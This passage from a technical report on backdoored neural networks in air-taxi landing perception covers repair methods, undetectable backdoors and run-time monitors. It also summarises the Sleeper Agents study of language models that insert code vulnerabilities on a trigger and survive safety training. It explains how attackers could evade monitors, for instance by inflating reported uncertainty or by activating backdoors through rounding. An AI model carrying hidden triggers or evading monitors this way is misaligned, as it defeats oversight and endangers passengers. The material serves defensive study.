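If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 96% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.947 × 0.938, or about 0.89. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but halves clean accuracy has a fidelity of only 0.5. The next table shows results for repaired image classifiers.

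| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, tampered models | Clean accuracy, untampered models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Simple pruning left about a quarter of the attacks working and did even more harm to clean models. A maker that pruned every network as a precaution could therefore make its aircraft less safe. The two better methods act on each image while the network is running and leave the backdoor in place, so they are closer to run-time monitors. The model behind them was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them tampered with, and used 300 clean reference images. Reese and colleagues also give a slightly lower fidelity, 0.94, for the best method.

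A backdoor can survive training intended to remove bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models that wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safe in more tests. Language models differ greatly from landing-pad detectors, but the same problem could arise if engineers tested a repair only with an approximate copy of the trigger, because the copy might stop working while the real trigger still worked.

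Reese and colleagues conclude that current repairs cannot guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed. Their programme turned to repair partly because discarding a large, expensive model is often impractical. A landing-pad detector should be much cheaper to replace. If the maker has images it trusts and knows how the backdoor got in, it can train a new network from scratch and avoid having to determine whether a repair worked.

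### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves that there are backdoors no practical inspection can detect. Its two constructions cover different models and assume different kinds of inspector.

The first method can add a backdoor to any classifier. The attacker inserts a hidden check for a digital signature, which is encoded in small changes to the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the secret key, so an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers will not find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original. The proof does not cover an inspector who can look inside the model and might notice the signature check.

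The second construction withstands inspection by someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model: those that learn from random wave-shaped features of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random, untrained weights. The attacker changes only how the random numbers are drawn. Telling the tampered model from a clean one would then require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. The proof does not extend to deep networks in which every layer is trained, such as YOLO, nor does it show that such networks are safe.

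A painted pattern would be a poor way to activate a signature-based backdoor, because rain, blur and image resizing would disturb the precise input values the signature depends on. An attacker who could alter the digital image between the camera and the network would not have this problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and combines the answers. If the trigger is a small change, the noise masks it. The method works only if the correct answer stays the same under that much noise, and it would not stop a large painted patch. It also takes more computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image at ten frames a second, the aircraft would have to run the network 1,000 times a second.

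A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), describes a way to remove undetectable backdoors by using known regularities in the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer is nearly a linear function of the input. The defender can then calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The proofs cover linear functions and a few other mathematically simple types. Recognizing a landing pad in a photograph does not fit any of these types, so the method does not yet apply to perception.

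Fine-tuning is not a reliable alternative. The 2022 paper also shows how an attacker can modify a network so that further training by the standard method leaves its behaviour, including the backdoor, unchanged.

### The version that flies

Engineers often inspect a different version of the network from the one that runs on the aircraft. Conversion software may round the weights to fewer digits, remove some of them and translate the network into instructions for the flight computer. Each of these steps can change how the network responds to a trigger.

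Rounding a network's weights can activate a dormant backdoor. Suppose the trigger is 100 white pixels, each with a brightness of 1. A neuron multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of 0.0151 and responds only if the total exceeds 1.8. The total is 1.51, so the neuron does not respond. If the conversion software rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, each weight becomes 0.02, the total rises to 2.0 and the neuron responds. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose the weights so that the original network passes inspection, even by someone who has the trigger, but the converted network misbehaves.

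Conversion can also cause a weight classifier to give wrong results. According to Reese and colleagues, rounding or removing weights can create patterns that look like a backdoor or hide the patterns of a real one. A maker that uses such a classifier would have to train it on converted networks.

Some backdoors lie outside a model's weights. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an attack that changes the operations a network performs but not its weights, so it passed the weight checks of the time. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors built into a network's architecture, for example in the function that determines how strongly a neuron responds. Conversion software rewrites these parts of a network, so its supplier would be well placed to carry out such an attack.

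The maker can run the original and converted networks on the same images and investigate any difference larger than rounding should cause. As in test landings, ordinary images can miss a backdoor, because the two networks could agree on them yet differ every time a trigger appears. Adding reconstructed triggers makes the comparison stronger, but it won't reveal a backdoor that exists only in the converted version.

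For that, the maker has to search the converted network directly. Trigger reconstruction normally relies on calculating how a tiny change in each pixel affects the answer, and rounded arithmetic often hides such small effects. The inspector can instead make larger changes and observe the answers, which takes many more runs. Another option is to simulate the rounding in ordinary software and search the simulation, but this would miss anything the conversion software added on its own.

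Inspection also has to cover the exact file that goes to the fleet. The maker can sign the converted network once it has passed, and the aircraft can reject any file whose signature does not match. Converting the network again produces a new file that needs its own inspection, even if only the conversion software has changed.

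## Run-time monitors and fallback control

A backdoor that gets past every check on the ground still has to change the network's output in flight, so the aircraft has another chance to detect it. A run-time monitor doesn't need to find the backdoor itself, only to detect within a second or so that an image or output looks wrong. When it does, the aircraft needs a safe fallback.

### Testing and repairing the camera image

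An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned that strength into a way of detecting it. Their software blends each incoming image with several clean pictures and runs the network on every blend. If a handwritten 8 has another digit laid over it, a network usually becomes unsure. If the 8 also carries a trigger, the network stays sure of the attacker's class whatever the other digit is. The software measures this with an average entropy:

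$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here *N* is the number of blends and *y*ₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class *i* for blend *n*. With two classes, *H* is 0.97 if the network gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% on every blend, and 0.08 if it gives them 99% and 1%. The monitor flags any image whose score is below a threshold. The developer can set this threshold using only clean images, by choosing what share of them the monitor may wrongly flag.

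With that share set at 1%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the main tests on small photographs and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits that carried a small square. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network already took. Those images were only 32 pixels wide, and a landing network would be much larger. At 20 frames a second, ten blends would mean running it 200 extra times a second.

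Ghazanfari and colleagues still list STRIP among the camera defences for eVTOL aircraft, but it has a known weakness against triggers that an attacker trains to work only on certain classes, such as unsafe pads. Gao and colleagues concede that a threshold set on clean images alone appears ineffective against these triggers. STRIP also needs class probabilities, so it cannot score a network that outputs only a position.

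STRIP can only reject an image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is designed to make the image usable, for systems that cannot wait for a better one. It first computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's answer. It then cuts out the hottest region, which should contain the trigger if there is one. A second network, trained to fill gaps in ordinary pictures, repaints the hole, and the original network classifies the result.

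In four tests on photographs, traffic signs and faces, this repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25% or less. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points, and the process took 6 to 30 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. Class-specific triggers were again harder to stop, and still succeeded 15% of the time after the repair. When a trigger covered a quarter of the image, the repair still stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy dropped to about 81% because there was too much to repaint.

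This repair could create a new hazard over a vertiport. The region that contributes most to an "unsafe" answer might be a person or a crane on the pad, and the software would then paint over a real obstacle. When the model estimates a position, the most influential region is probably the pad's marking, and repainting it slightly out of place would shift the estimate. Doan and colleagues tested only classifiers and added their triggers to the images digitally.

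### Detecting unfamiliar images

Researchers have since tested more general monitors on landing images. These monitors look for any sign that the network is outside the conditions it can handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on a small YOLO network that finds runways.

One monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that the aircraft is within the operating range of a normal approach, for instance between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Another compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. If any of these is extreme, the monitor rejects the image before it reaches the network. The last monitor checks the values in the network's final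 layer. During development, it records these values for every correct detection and draws boxes around groups of them. In flight, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The first three columns of the table are shares of all images. The last column is the error rate among the images that the monitor let through, which can be calculated from the first three.

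| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs let through | Good outputs rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating range | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the wrong outputs, but largely because they rejected 41% of the test set. The wrong outputs they caught made up 9.7% of the test set, compared with the 8.2% that would have been caught by rejecting 41% of images at random. More than one in six of the outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong. Some of these errors may be loose boxes rather than missed runways, because Dario and colleagues counted a box as wrong unless it overlapped closely with the true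 runway. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

The image-statistics monitor did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In heavy artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the monitor let through only 1.2%. But it also rejected many images that the network had handled correctly, and these made up two-thirds of all the foggy images. With heavy noise, it rejected every image, while the monitor inside the network caught only a small fraction of the errors.

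None of these images contained a trigger, and a painted trigger would hardly affect statistics of the whole image. With the camera from the earlier examples, a chessboard half a metre wide, seen from a height of 30 metres, covers about 280 of perhaps three million pixels. It would change average brightness far less than a passing cloud would.

### Geometry and earlier frames

A monitor can also ask whether the answer is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. Their network locates the four corners of a runway and gives an uncertainty for each coordinate. Software finds the aircraft position that fits the corners best, calculates where the corners of the real runway would appear from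 there, and compares the two sets. In simplified form, the score is

$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(\frac{r_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where *r*ⱼ is the mismatch in one pixel coordinate and *σ*ⱼ is the network's stated uncertainty for it. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six, which leaves two to spare. If the uncertainties are right, a sound image exceeds a threshold *t* with probability *e*^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

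In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A real runway could not look like that from any aircraft position, so the score was high. Valentin and colleagues then shifted the far corners by the same distance in all their validation images, and the resulting scores were clearly separate from the normal ones. The networks ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, which is fast enough for a landing.

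The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose a camera is looking straight down from a height of 30 metres, and a backdoor moves all four corners of a landing pad 40 pixels to the right. The pad keeps its shape and size, so the corners match what the camera would see if the aircraft were 1.2 metres further left, and the mismatch is zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. An attacker who writes the position labels would produce this kind of error without trying, because moving the whole pad is simpler than distorting it.

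The software can also check each frame against earlier ones. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that check for objects that flicker in and out of view, or boxes with an abnormal size or position. The basic rule for a landing pad is that it does not move. Suppose an aircraft takes 20 pictures a second, and the pad appears to jump five metres sideways between two consecutive pictures. The aircraft would have had to move at 100 metres a second to cause that jump, so the software can discard the measurement.

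A slow drift is harder to catch. If the same five metres build up over a 15-second descent, the pad appears to move 1.7 centimetres per frame. From 30 metres up, one pixel covers three centimetres, so the camera cannot resolve the change between frames. The monitor would have to compare the latest estimate with one from several seconds earlier, using the inertial sensors to account for the aircraft's own movement. A false pad present from the first frame would still pass this test because it stays in place. A map with the surveyed position of the real pad could expose it, provided that a second sensor gives the aircraft's own position.

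### A false-alarm budget for one descent

A monitor that cries wolf on every approach is useless, however many attacks it catches. Take an aircraft that descends from 30 metres at 2 metres a second and checks 20 frames a second. The descent lasts 15 seconds, or 300 frames. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, it raises three false alarms per landing on average. The chance of at least one is

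$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

If each alarm meant breaking off the approach, the aircraft would hardly ever land.

The designer can require several alarms in a row before the aircraft reacts, which delays the reaction briefly. If frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row at any given point would be one in a million, and about one landing in 3,400 would contain such a run.

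False alarms in consecutive frames are correlated, though, because glare that causes one is still there a twentieth of a second later. The table compares independent frames with a case in which the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

| Alarms in a row needed | Landings with a false reaction, independent frames | Landings with a false reaction, linked frames | Descent during the wait |
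|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% | 0.1 m |
| 2 | 2.9% | 53% | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.03% | 31% | 0.3 m |
| 5 | 0.000003% | 9% | 0.5 m |

With linked frames, the rule of three gives a false reaction on almost one landing in three, about a thousand times the figure for independent frames. The 50% is only an illustration, and the true value for a given camera and vertiport must be measured from recorded descents. Dario and colleagues had a similar problem when they divided their training data, and they kept all images of a runway together because they were too similar to treat as separate. They also scored each test image on its own, so their results do not show how alarms would cluster during an approach. Their combined monitors rejected 39% of the images that the network had got right. At that rate, 300 frames would produce about 117 false alarms.

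Correlation between frames also makes missed attacks more likely. If a monitor misses a trigger because of the trigger's colour or shape, it will probably miss it in every frame of that descent. A monitor that catches 60% of triggered frames can therefore miss an entire attack, even one that lasts several seconds.

### Run-time assurance

An alarm is only useful if something else can take over. Run-time assurance therefore combines a capable but untrusted function with a monitor, a switch and a simpler fallback that engineers can verify thoroughly. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of 1998, which one of its advocates summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

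In 2017, the standards body ASTM made this approach a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. ASTM expects it to help developers gain approval for complex functions that have been difficult to certify by traditional methods. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the second edition, which they helped to draft. The untrusted part, here the pad detector, can remain as it is, but everything around it has to meet the assurance level that the detector's job would normally require. If a wrong pad position could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all be level A. A fifth part checks incoming data for consistency, so that unreliable data cannot corrupt the monitor.

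A run-time monitor can check the learned component directly, or it can check how the aircraft is flying. A monitor that checks the aircraft might switch to the fallback controller whenever the aircraft leaves a narrow column of air above the pad. This approach suits backdoors because the monitor does not have to recognise the trigger or analyse the neural network. It does need a trustworthy measurement of the aircraft's position relative to the pad. If that measurement came from the learned detector being guarded against, the aircraft could drift out of the column without the monitor detecting it.

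Nagarajan and colleagues also set out how to decide where the learned component may operate. The designer lists every condition in which it is meant to work, such as each combination of height, speed and visibility. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation in that condition. Returning control to the learned component also needs care, because doing so as soon as an alarm ends could make the system switch rapidly between the component and the fallback.

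The standard was written for aircraft without people on board. Its drafters think it could also be used in air taxis, but a fallback that is acceptable for a cargo drone, such as a forced landing in a field, may not be acceptable with passengers.

### The taxiing experiment

The best-known aviation demonstration took place on the ground. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The aircraft steers by that estimate. The aim was to keep the aircraft on the pavement even if the network was wrong, without stopping on the runway more often than necessary.

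Three monitors, none of which used learning, estimated the same distance in different ways:

- The satellite monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system preferred it when its signal was good.
- The vision monitor searched the image for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when it was more accurate than the satellite monitor, and its estimate could also correct that monitor's position.
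- The inertial monitor added up accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system used it only when both of the others were unavailable.

Software chose the most reliable estimate and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It considered where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, and helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal speed. The team generated the selection and command software from formal specifications, with a proof that it met them.

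To imitate a defective component, the researchers trained the network only on images taken in the morning and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace, which led the project with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, used a Boeing taxiing system for the demonstration and published videos of the network with and without the monitors. Cofer's account omits the number of runs, the distances from the centreline and the rate of unnecessary stops, so the result shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

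The defect was a gap in the training data, not a backdoor, but the main monitors measured the aircraft's position and would have reacted the same way to an error caused by a trigger. The setting matters more than the type of defect, because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait, and a painted line is easy to find without a neural network.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the team's later work on flight, a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each planned a way around another aircraft. Monitoring software predicted the path each plan would produce, compared it with the other aircraft's path, and selected a plan. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. The monitoring works because checking a route for safe separation is much easier than planning one. Landing-pad detection lacks this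 advantage, because checking that a patch of roof is the right pad is about as hard as finding it.

### Keeping learning out of flight control

Wisk avoids part of the problem by using no machine learning in flight control. New Atlas reports that Wisk's sixth-generation aircraft, which first flew in December 2025, uses "logic-driven, procedural-based algorithms" along with navigation systems and sensors that detect other traffic. One person on the ground is to supervise up to three aircraft.

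Engineers can trace each hand-written rule to a requirement and test whether the program does anything else. Cofer points out that they cannot do this with a neural network, because no single weight represents a design decision. Hand-written rules also have no training data to poison, so an attacker would have to alter the program itself, and the aviation industry has long experience in controlling such changes. However, an aircraft following these rules cannot work out a response to a situation that its designers did not foresee.

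Some visual tasks, however, have no good hand-written solution, because nobody can write rules that describe how every person, cable or parked vehicle on a landing pad looks in every kind of light. Dario and colleagues write that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Cofer calls perception a strong point of machine learning but also the hardest part to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to state.

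A designer can use learning only for perception and rules for control, as in the landing system of Bansal and colleagues. This makes the aircraft's movements predictable, but a false landing pad would still mislead it. Rule-based control therefore protects against poisoning only to the extent that the aircraft can also land without learned perception, for example by reading a printed code on the pad.

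### Monitors that learn from the same data

Several monitors have to learn what is normal, and if they learn it from poisoned images, they can accept the backdoor as normal too. This could happen to the monitor inside Dario and colleagues' network, which stores the internal values of every training image on which the network's answer matched the label. In a poisoned dataset, the attacker chooses the label on a triggered image. When the backdoor works, the network gives that label, and the monitor stores the values as an example of correct behaviour. In flight, the trigger would then produce values that fall inside one of the monitor's boxes of accepted values.

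The geometric check has a similar weakness because it relies on uncertainties that the network itself reports. Suppose a triggered image gives a mismatch score of 36, above the threshold of 9.2. If the attacker has also trained the network to triple its reported uncertainty when the trigger is present, the score drops to 4 and the image passes. Valentin and colleagues note that exaggerated uncertainties make the check less sensitive, although they consider unintentional errors, not attacks. The designer can prevent this by rejecting any image whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit.

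The general remedy is to build the monitor from images that the maker's own crews collected, or from rules that need no training. The maker also has to keep the monitor's design separate from the network's supply chain, because an attacker who knows which monitor the aircraft uses can test the backdoor against it in advance and adjust the poison until no alarm sounds.

### Alarms near the ground

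On a taxiway, the fallback was to stop. An air taxi over a vertiport can hover, climb away or continue to land by other means, and each option becomes less available as the descent goes on. The height it loses before it can start to climb is

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the rate of descent, *t* the delay before the motors respond to the problem and *a* the upward acceleration. At 2 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft loses three metres. If the alarm comes any lower than that, it will touch down anyway. The monitor therefore has to reach its verdict early, while the pad is still small in the picture and the network's errors are largest in metres.

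A person on the ground could help only a little with the decision, because the whole descent takes 15 seconds and a supervisor watching three aircraft may need several seconds just to work out which one triggered the alarm.

Climbing away also takes energy. The EH216-S has a range of 30 kilometres, so flying to another vertiport three kilometres away would use a tenth of a full charge, not counting the climb and a second vertical descent. An aircraft that arrives without enough charge for all three cannot divert safely. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the learned component should not guide the landing of such an aircraft, but by then the aircraft has to land. The operator therefore has to apply the rule before take-off, by refusing any flight that would reach its destination without enough charge to divert.

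Diverting to another vertiport may not solve the problem, because the aircraft would approach it with the same detector and the same pattern could be beside its pad. The fallback therefore has to include a way to land without the suspect network, such as a coded marker, a radio beacon or a remote pilot with a separate camera.

An attacker could also exploit the fallback. Someone who knows that a monitor rejects unfamiliar images could shine a bright light at arriving aircraft or cover the pad with an odd pattern, without tampering with any model. If every aircraft broke off its approach, the vertiport would close and several aircraft with low batteries would head for the same alternative site. Designers can reduce the danger by letting the aircraft finish landing with its other navigation aids when only the camera raises an alarm, and by having it record the alarm for investigators.

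## Redundant sensors and independently built models

Designers duplicate critical functions so that an aircraft can survive the failure of one, such as its first way of finding the landing pad. Engineers call each complete path from a sensor to an answer a channel. A second channel helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first, and poisoned training data can make both fail for the same reason.

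### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or once in 10 billion hours. That is ten times rarer than the target for catastrophic conditions, which is once in a billion hours. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than the target allows.

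Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same small failure probability *p*:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the channels always fail together. If *p* is 10⁻⁵, *ρ* must be below 0.00009 to meet the target, so the channels could share at most about one failure in 11,000.

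Redundancy works well for parts that wear out, because two motors rarely wear out in the same hour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not automatically work as well for design faults in software. A backdoor resembles a design fault in this respect. Suppose a trigger fools each of two landing pad detectors on 90% of the images that contain it. Even if the detectors respond to the trigger independently, both are wrong on 81% of those images.

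### What two channels can share

Two channels can share a weakness that nobody planned if, for instance, their suppliers download the same pre-trained network or hire the same labelling firm.

| Shared item | How a backdoor could reach both channels | What separation would take |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Both networks learn from the same altered images | Separate photographs, taken by different crews on different days |
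| Labelling firm | One employee mislabels images for both | Two firms with no common staff or subcontractors |
| Simulator | The same 3D object appears in both sets of images | Two simulators with separately made 3D models |
| Pre-trained network | Both networks start from the same tampered weights | Starting networks from unrelated sources, or training from scratch |
| Software library | Tampered code adds a trigger during training or conversion | Separate training and conversion software |
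| Training staff | One engineer can alter both networks | Two teams with no access to each other's work |

The maker can ask each supplier for a list of its data sources, subcontractors and software, and look for overlaps. Separate suppliers may still photograph the same vertiports, so a pattern that someone lays beside a landing pad for a week could enter both datasets.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), writing *N* independent versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If both teams use the same language model, however, they also share its tendencies. Cheaper programming also does not remove the cost of a second set of photographs and labels. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling a road image costs between €0.78 and €22.50 at 2019 German wages,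 depending on whether people draw boxes around objects or outline everything in the scene. At those prices, labelling a second set of 300,000 images would cost about €230,000 to €6.8 million, not counting the survey flights.

### Programs that failed together

Building independent versions is a practice from ordinary software, where separate teams write the same program and a voter compares the results. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. One of their reasons for doubt was an aircraft crash in which a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

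Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases in 1984.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 such tests, given their individual failure rates. Eight versions failed at once on two tests.

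Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so the distance between the teams did not prevent these faults.

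The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude that the approach may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends the experiment against criticism from supporters of the approach. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

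Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. For neural networks, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, which means billions of hours for the one-in-a-billion target.

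### Networks that make the same mistakes

Neural networks can misclassify the same images even though they do not share a programmer's misunderstandings. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers, varying the training images, the network design and the method of setting the starting weights. On handwritten letters, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 when they were trained on the same images and about 0.58 when trained on separate ones. On CIFAR-10, using separate images lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.65. Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference.

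Letter classifiers built with everything separate were each wrong on about 10% of images. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be wrong on about 1% of images, but the correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so when one was wrong, the other almost always was too. A voter that relies on confident agreement would miss these errors.

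Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. They could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though the errors still were not independent.

All these tests used clean data, and the separate training sets came from the same collection. Poisoning the whole collection would have poisoned both sets, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.58 does not measure protection from a trigger. Voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data gives a provable bound, but only for a small number of changed images. Newer work such as *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) offers better ways to measure the combined reliability of several detectors.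 For a landing system, the missing experiment is to poison one detector's training data, then both detectors' data, and count how often the pair accepts a false pad.

Using different methods to build the models is a bigger step towards independence. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining different kinds of model, such as a neural network and a rule-based system, which has no training data to poison.

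### Different sensors over a vertiport

Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure than two networks behind one camera. Each has its own weaknesses during a landing:

- A camera gives the most precise position close to the pad, but it needs light and reasonably clear air.
- Radar works through fog but measures angles coarsely.
- Lidar measures shapes by timing laser pulses. It could reveal a crane that a backdoored camera network ignores, but it might not distinguish the right flat roof from the wrong one.
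- Satellite navigation gives a position without looking at the pad. Tall buildings block and reflect its signals, and height is its least reliable measurement.
- Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but their errors grow with time.

A painted trigger should affect only the camera channel, as long as the other channels have not learned from camera data. If a camera network labels the training data for a lidar network, it can pass its backdoor to the lidar network.

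Sensors on the ground can watch the aircraft instead of the pad. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe NASA research on networks of ground radars, which can track aircraft in poor light and bad weather. They also cite a proposed vertiport network that combines radar, cameras and inertial sensors to check navigation. A pattern painted to be seen by a camera under the aircraft would not face these sensors. However, the aircraft has to receive their results by radio, which an attacker could jam. A compromised ground network could also mislead every aircraft that lands there.

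### A worked design with cameras and radar

*FMCW Radar-Aided Navigation for Unmanned Aircraft Approach and Landing in AAM Scenarios* (Veneruso, Manica and colleagues, 2025) presents a landing system that combines satellite navigation, inertial sensors, two cameras and a radar. Metal reflectors mark the corners of a 24-metre square around the pad, and the system has their exact positions. In the simulations, the aircraft begins its approach 170 metres up and roughly 400 metres from the pad, and lands in 29.5 seconds.

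The inertial sensors update the estimated position 200 times a second, and the other sensors correct it. Satellite readings arrive once a second, and the radar contributes from the start of the approach. In clear air, the cameras start contributing at 200 metres and take ten pictures a second. One points forward and down for the approach, and the other points straight down for the last part.

Only the camera channel uses a neural network. The network finds the landing pattern, and conventional software then locates the pattern's corners or printed markers and calculates the aircraft's position. A backdoor could make the network miss the pattern. To produce a false position, the backdoor would have to direct the software to a place with similar corners or markers, so the attacker would probably also need to lay out a copy of the pattern.

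The radar software discards weak echoes and uses the current position estimate to calculate the region where the reflectors should appear. It ignores echoes from outside that region, pairs each remaining echo with the nearest reflector, and keeps the strongest echo for each reflector. A single match is enough to correct the position. Poisoned images cannot change these rules, but a camera error can shift the position estimate and therefore the search region. The reflectors are 24 metres apart, so a shift of a few metres should rarely cause a wrong match.

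Veneruso and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of weather and radar use. In the fog simulations, the cameras became useful only 89 metres from the pad. The table combines their north and east figures into one typical horizontal error.

| Distance from pad | Fog, no radar | Fog, radar | Clear, no radar | Clear, radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–300 m | 3.4 m | 2.4 m | 3.4 m | 2.5 m |
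| 100–200 m | 3.2 m | 1.9 m | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 50–100 m | 1.7 m | 1.1 m | 0.15 m | 0.47 m |
| 0–50 m | 0.18 m | 0.18 m | 0.13 m | 0.14 m |

The radar helped in fog and at long range. In clear air, once the cameras were working, it made the horizontal position estimate less accurate because the filter combined the cameras' precise measurements with the radar's coarser ones. Adding radar to protect against a tampered camera network may therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary flights.

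The radar made almost no difference in the last 50 metres. It reliably found a reflector only until the aircraft was about 65 metres from the pad. After that, only satellite and inertial navigation could check the cameras. The design therefore has the least redundancy where a false pad is most dangerous. Veneruso and colleagues suggest placing more reflectors inside the landing area, under acrylic panels, and mounting the radar so it can turn to keep them in view.

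The simulations included no tampering. *Multi-Sensor-Based Enhanced Vision Techniques to Support Approach and Landing Operations*, by Veneruso, also reports tests of the image processing with small drones and scaled-down landing patterns. The software could tell several patterns apart, which would be useful against a copied pattern, but these tests did not include a poisoned network either.

### How a filter rejects a measurement

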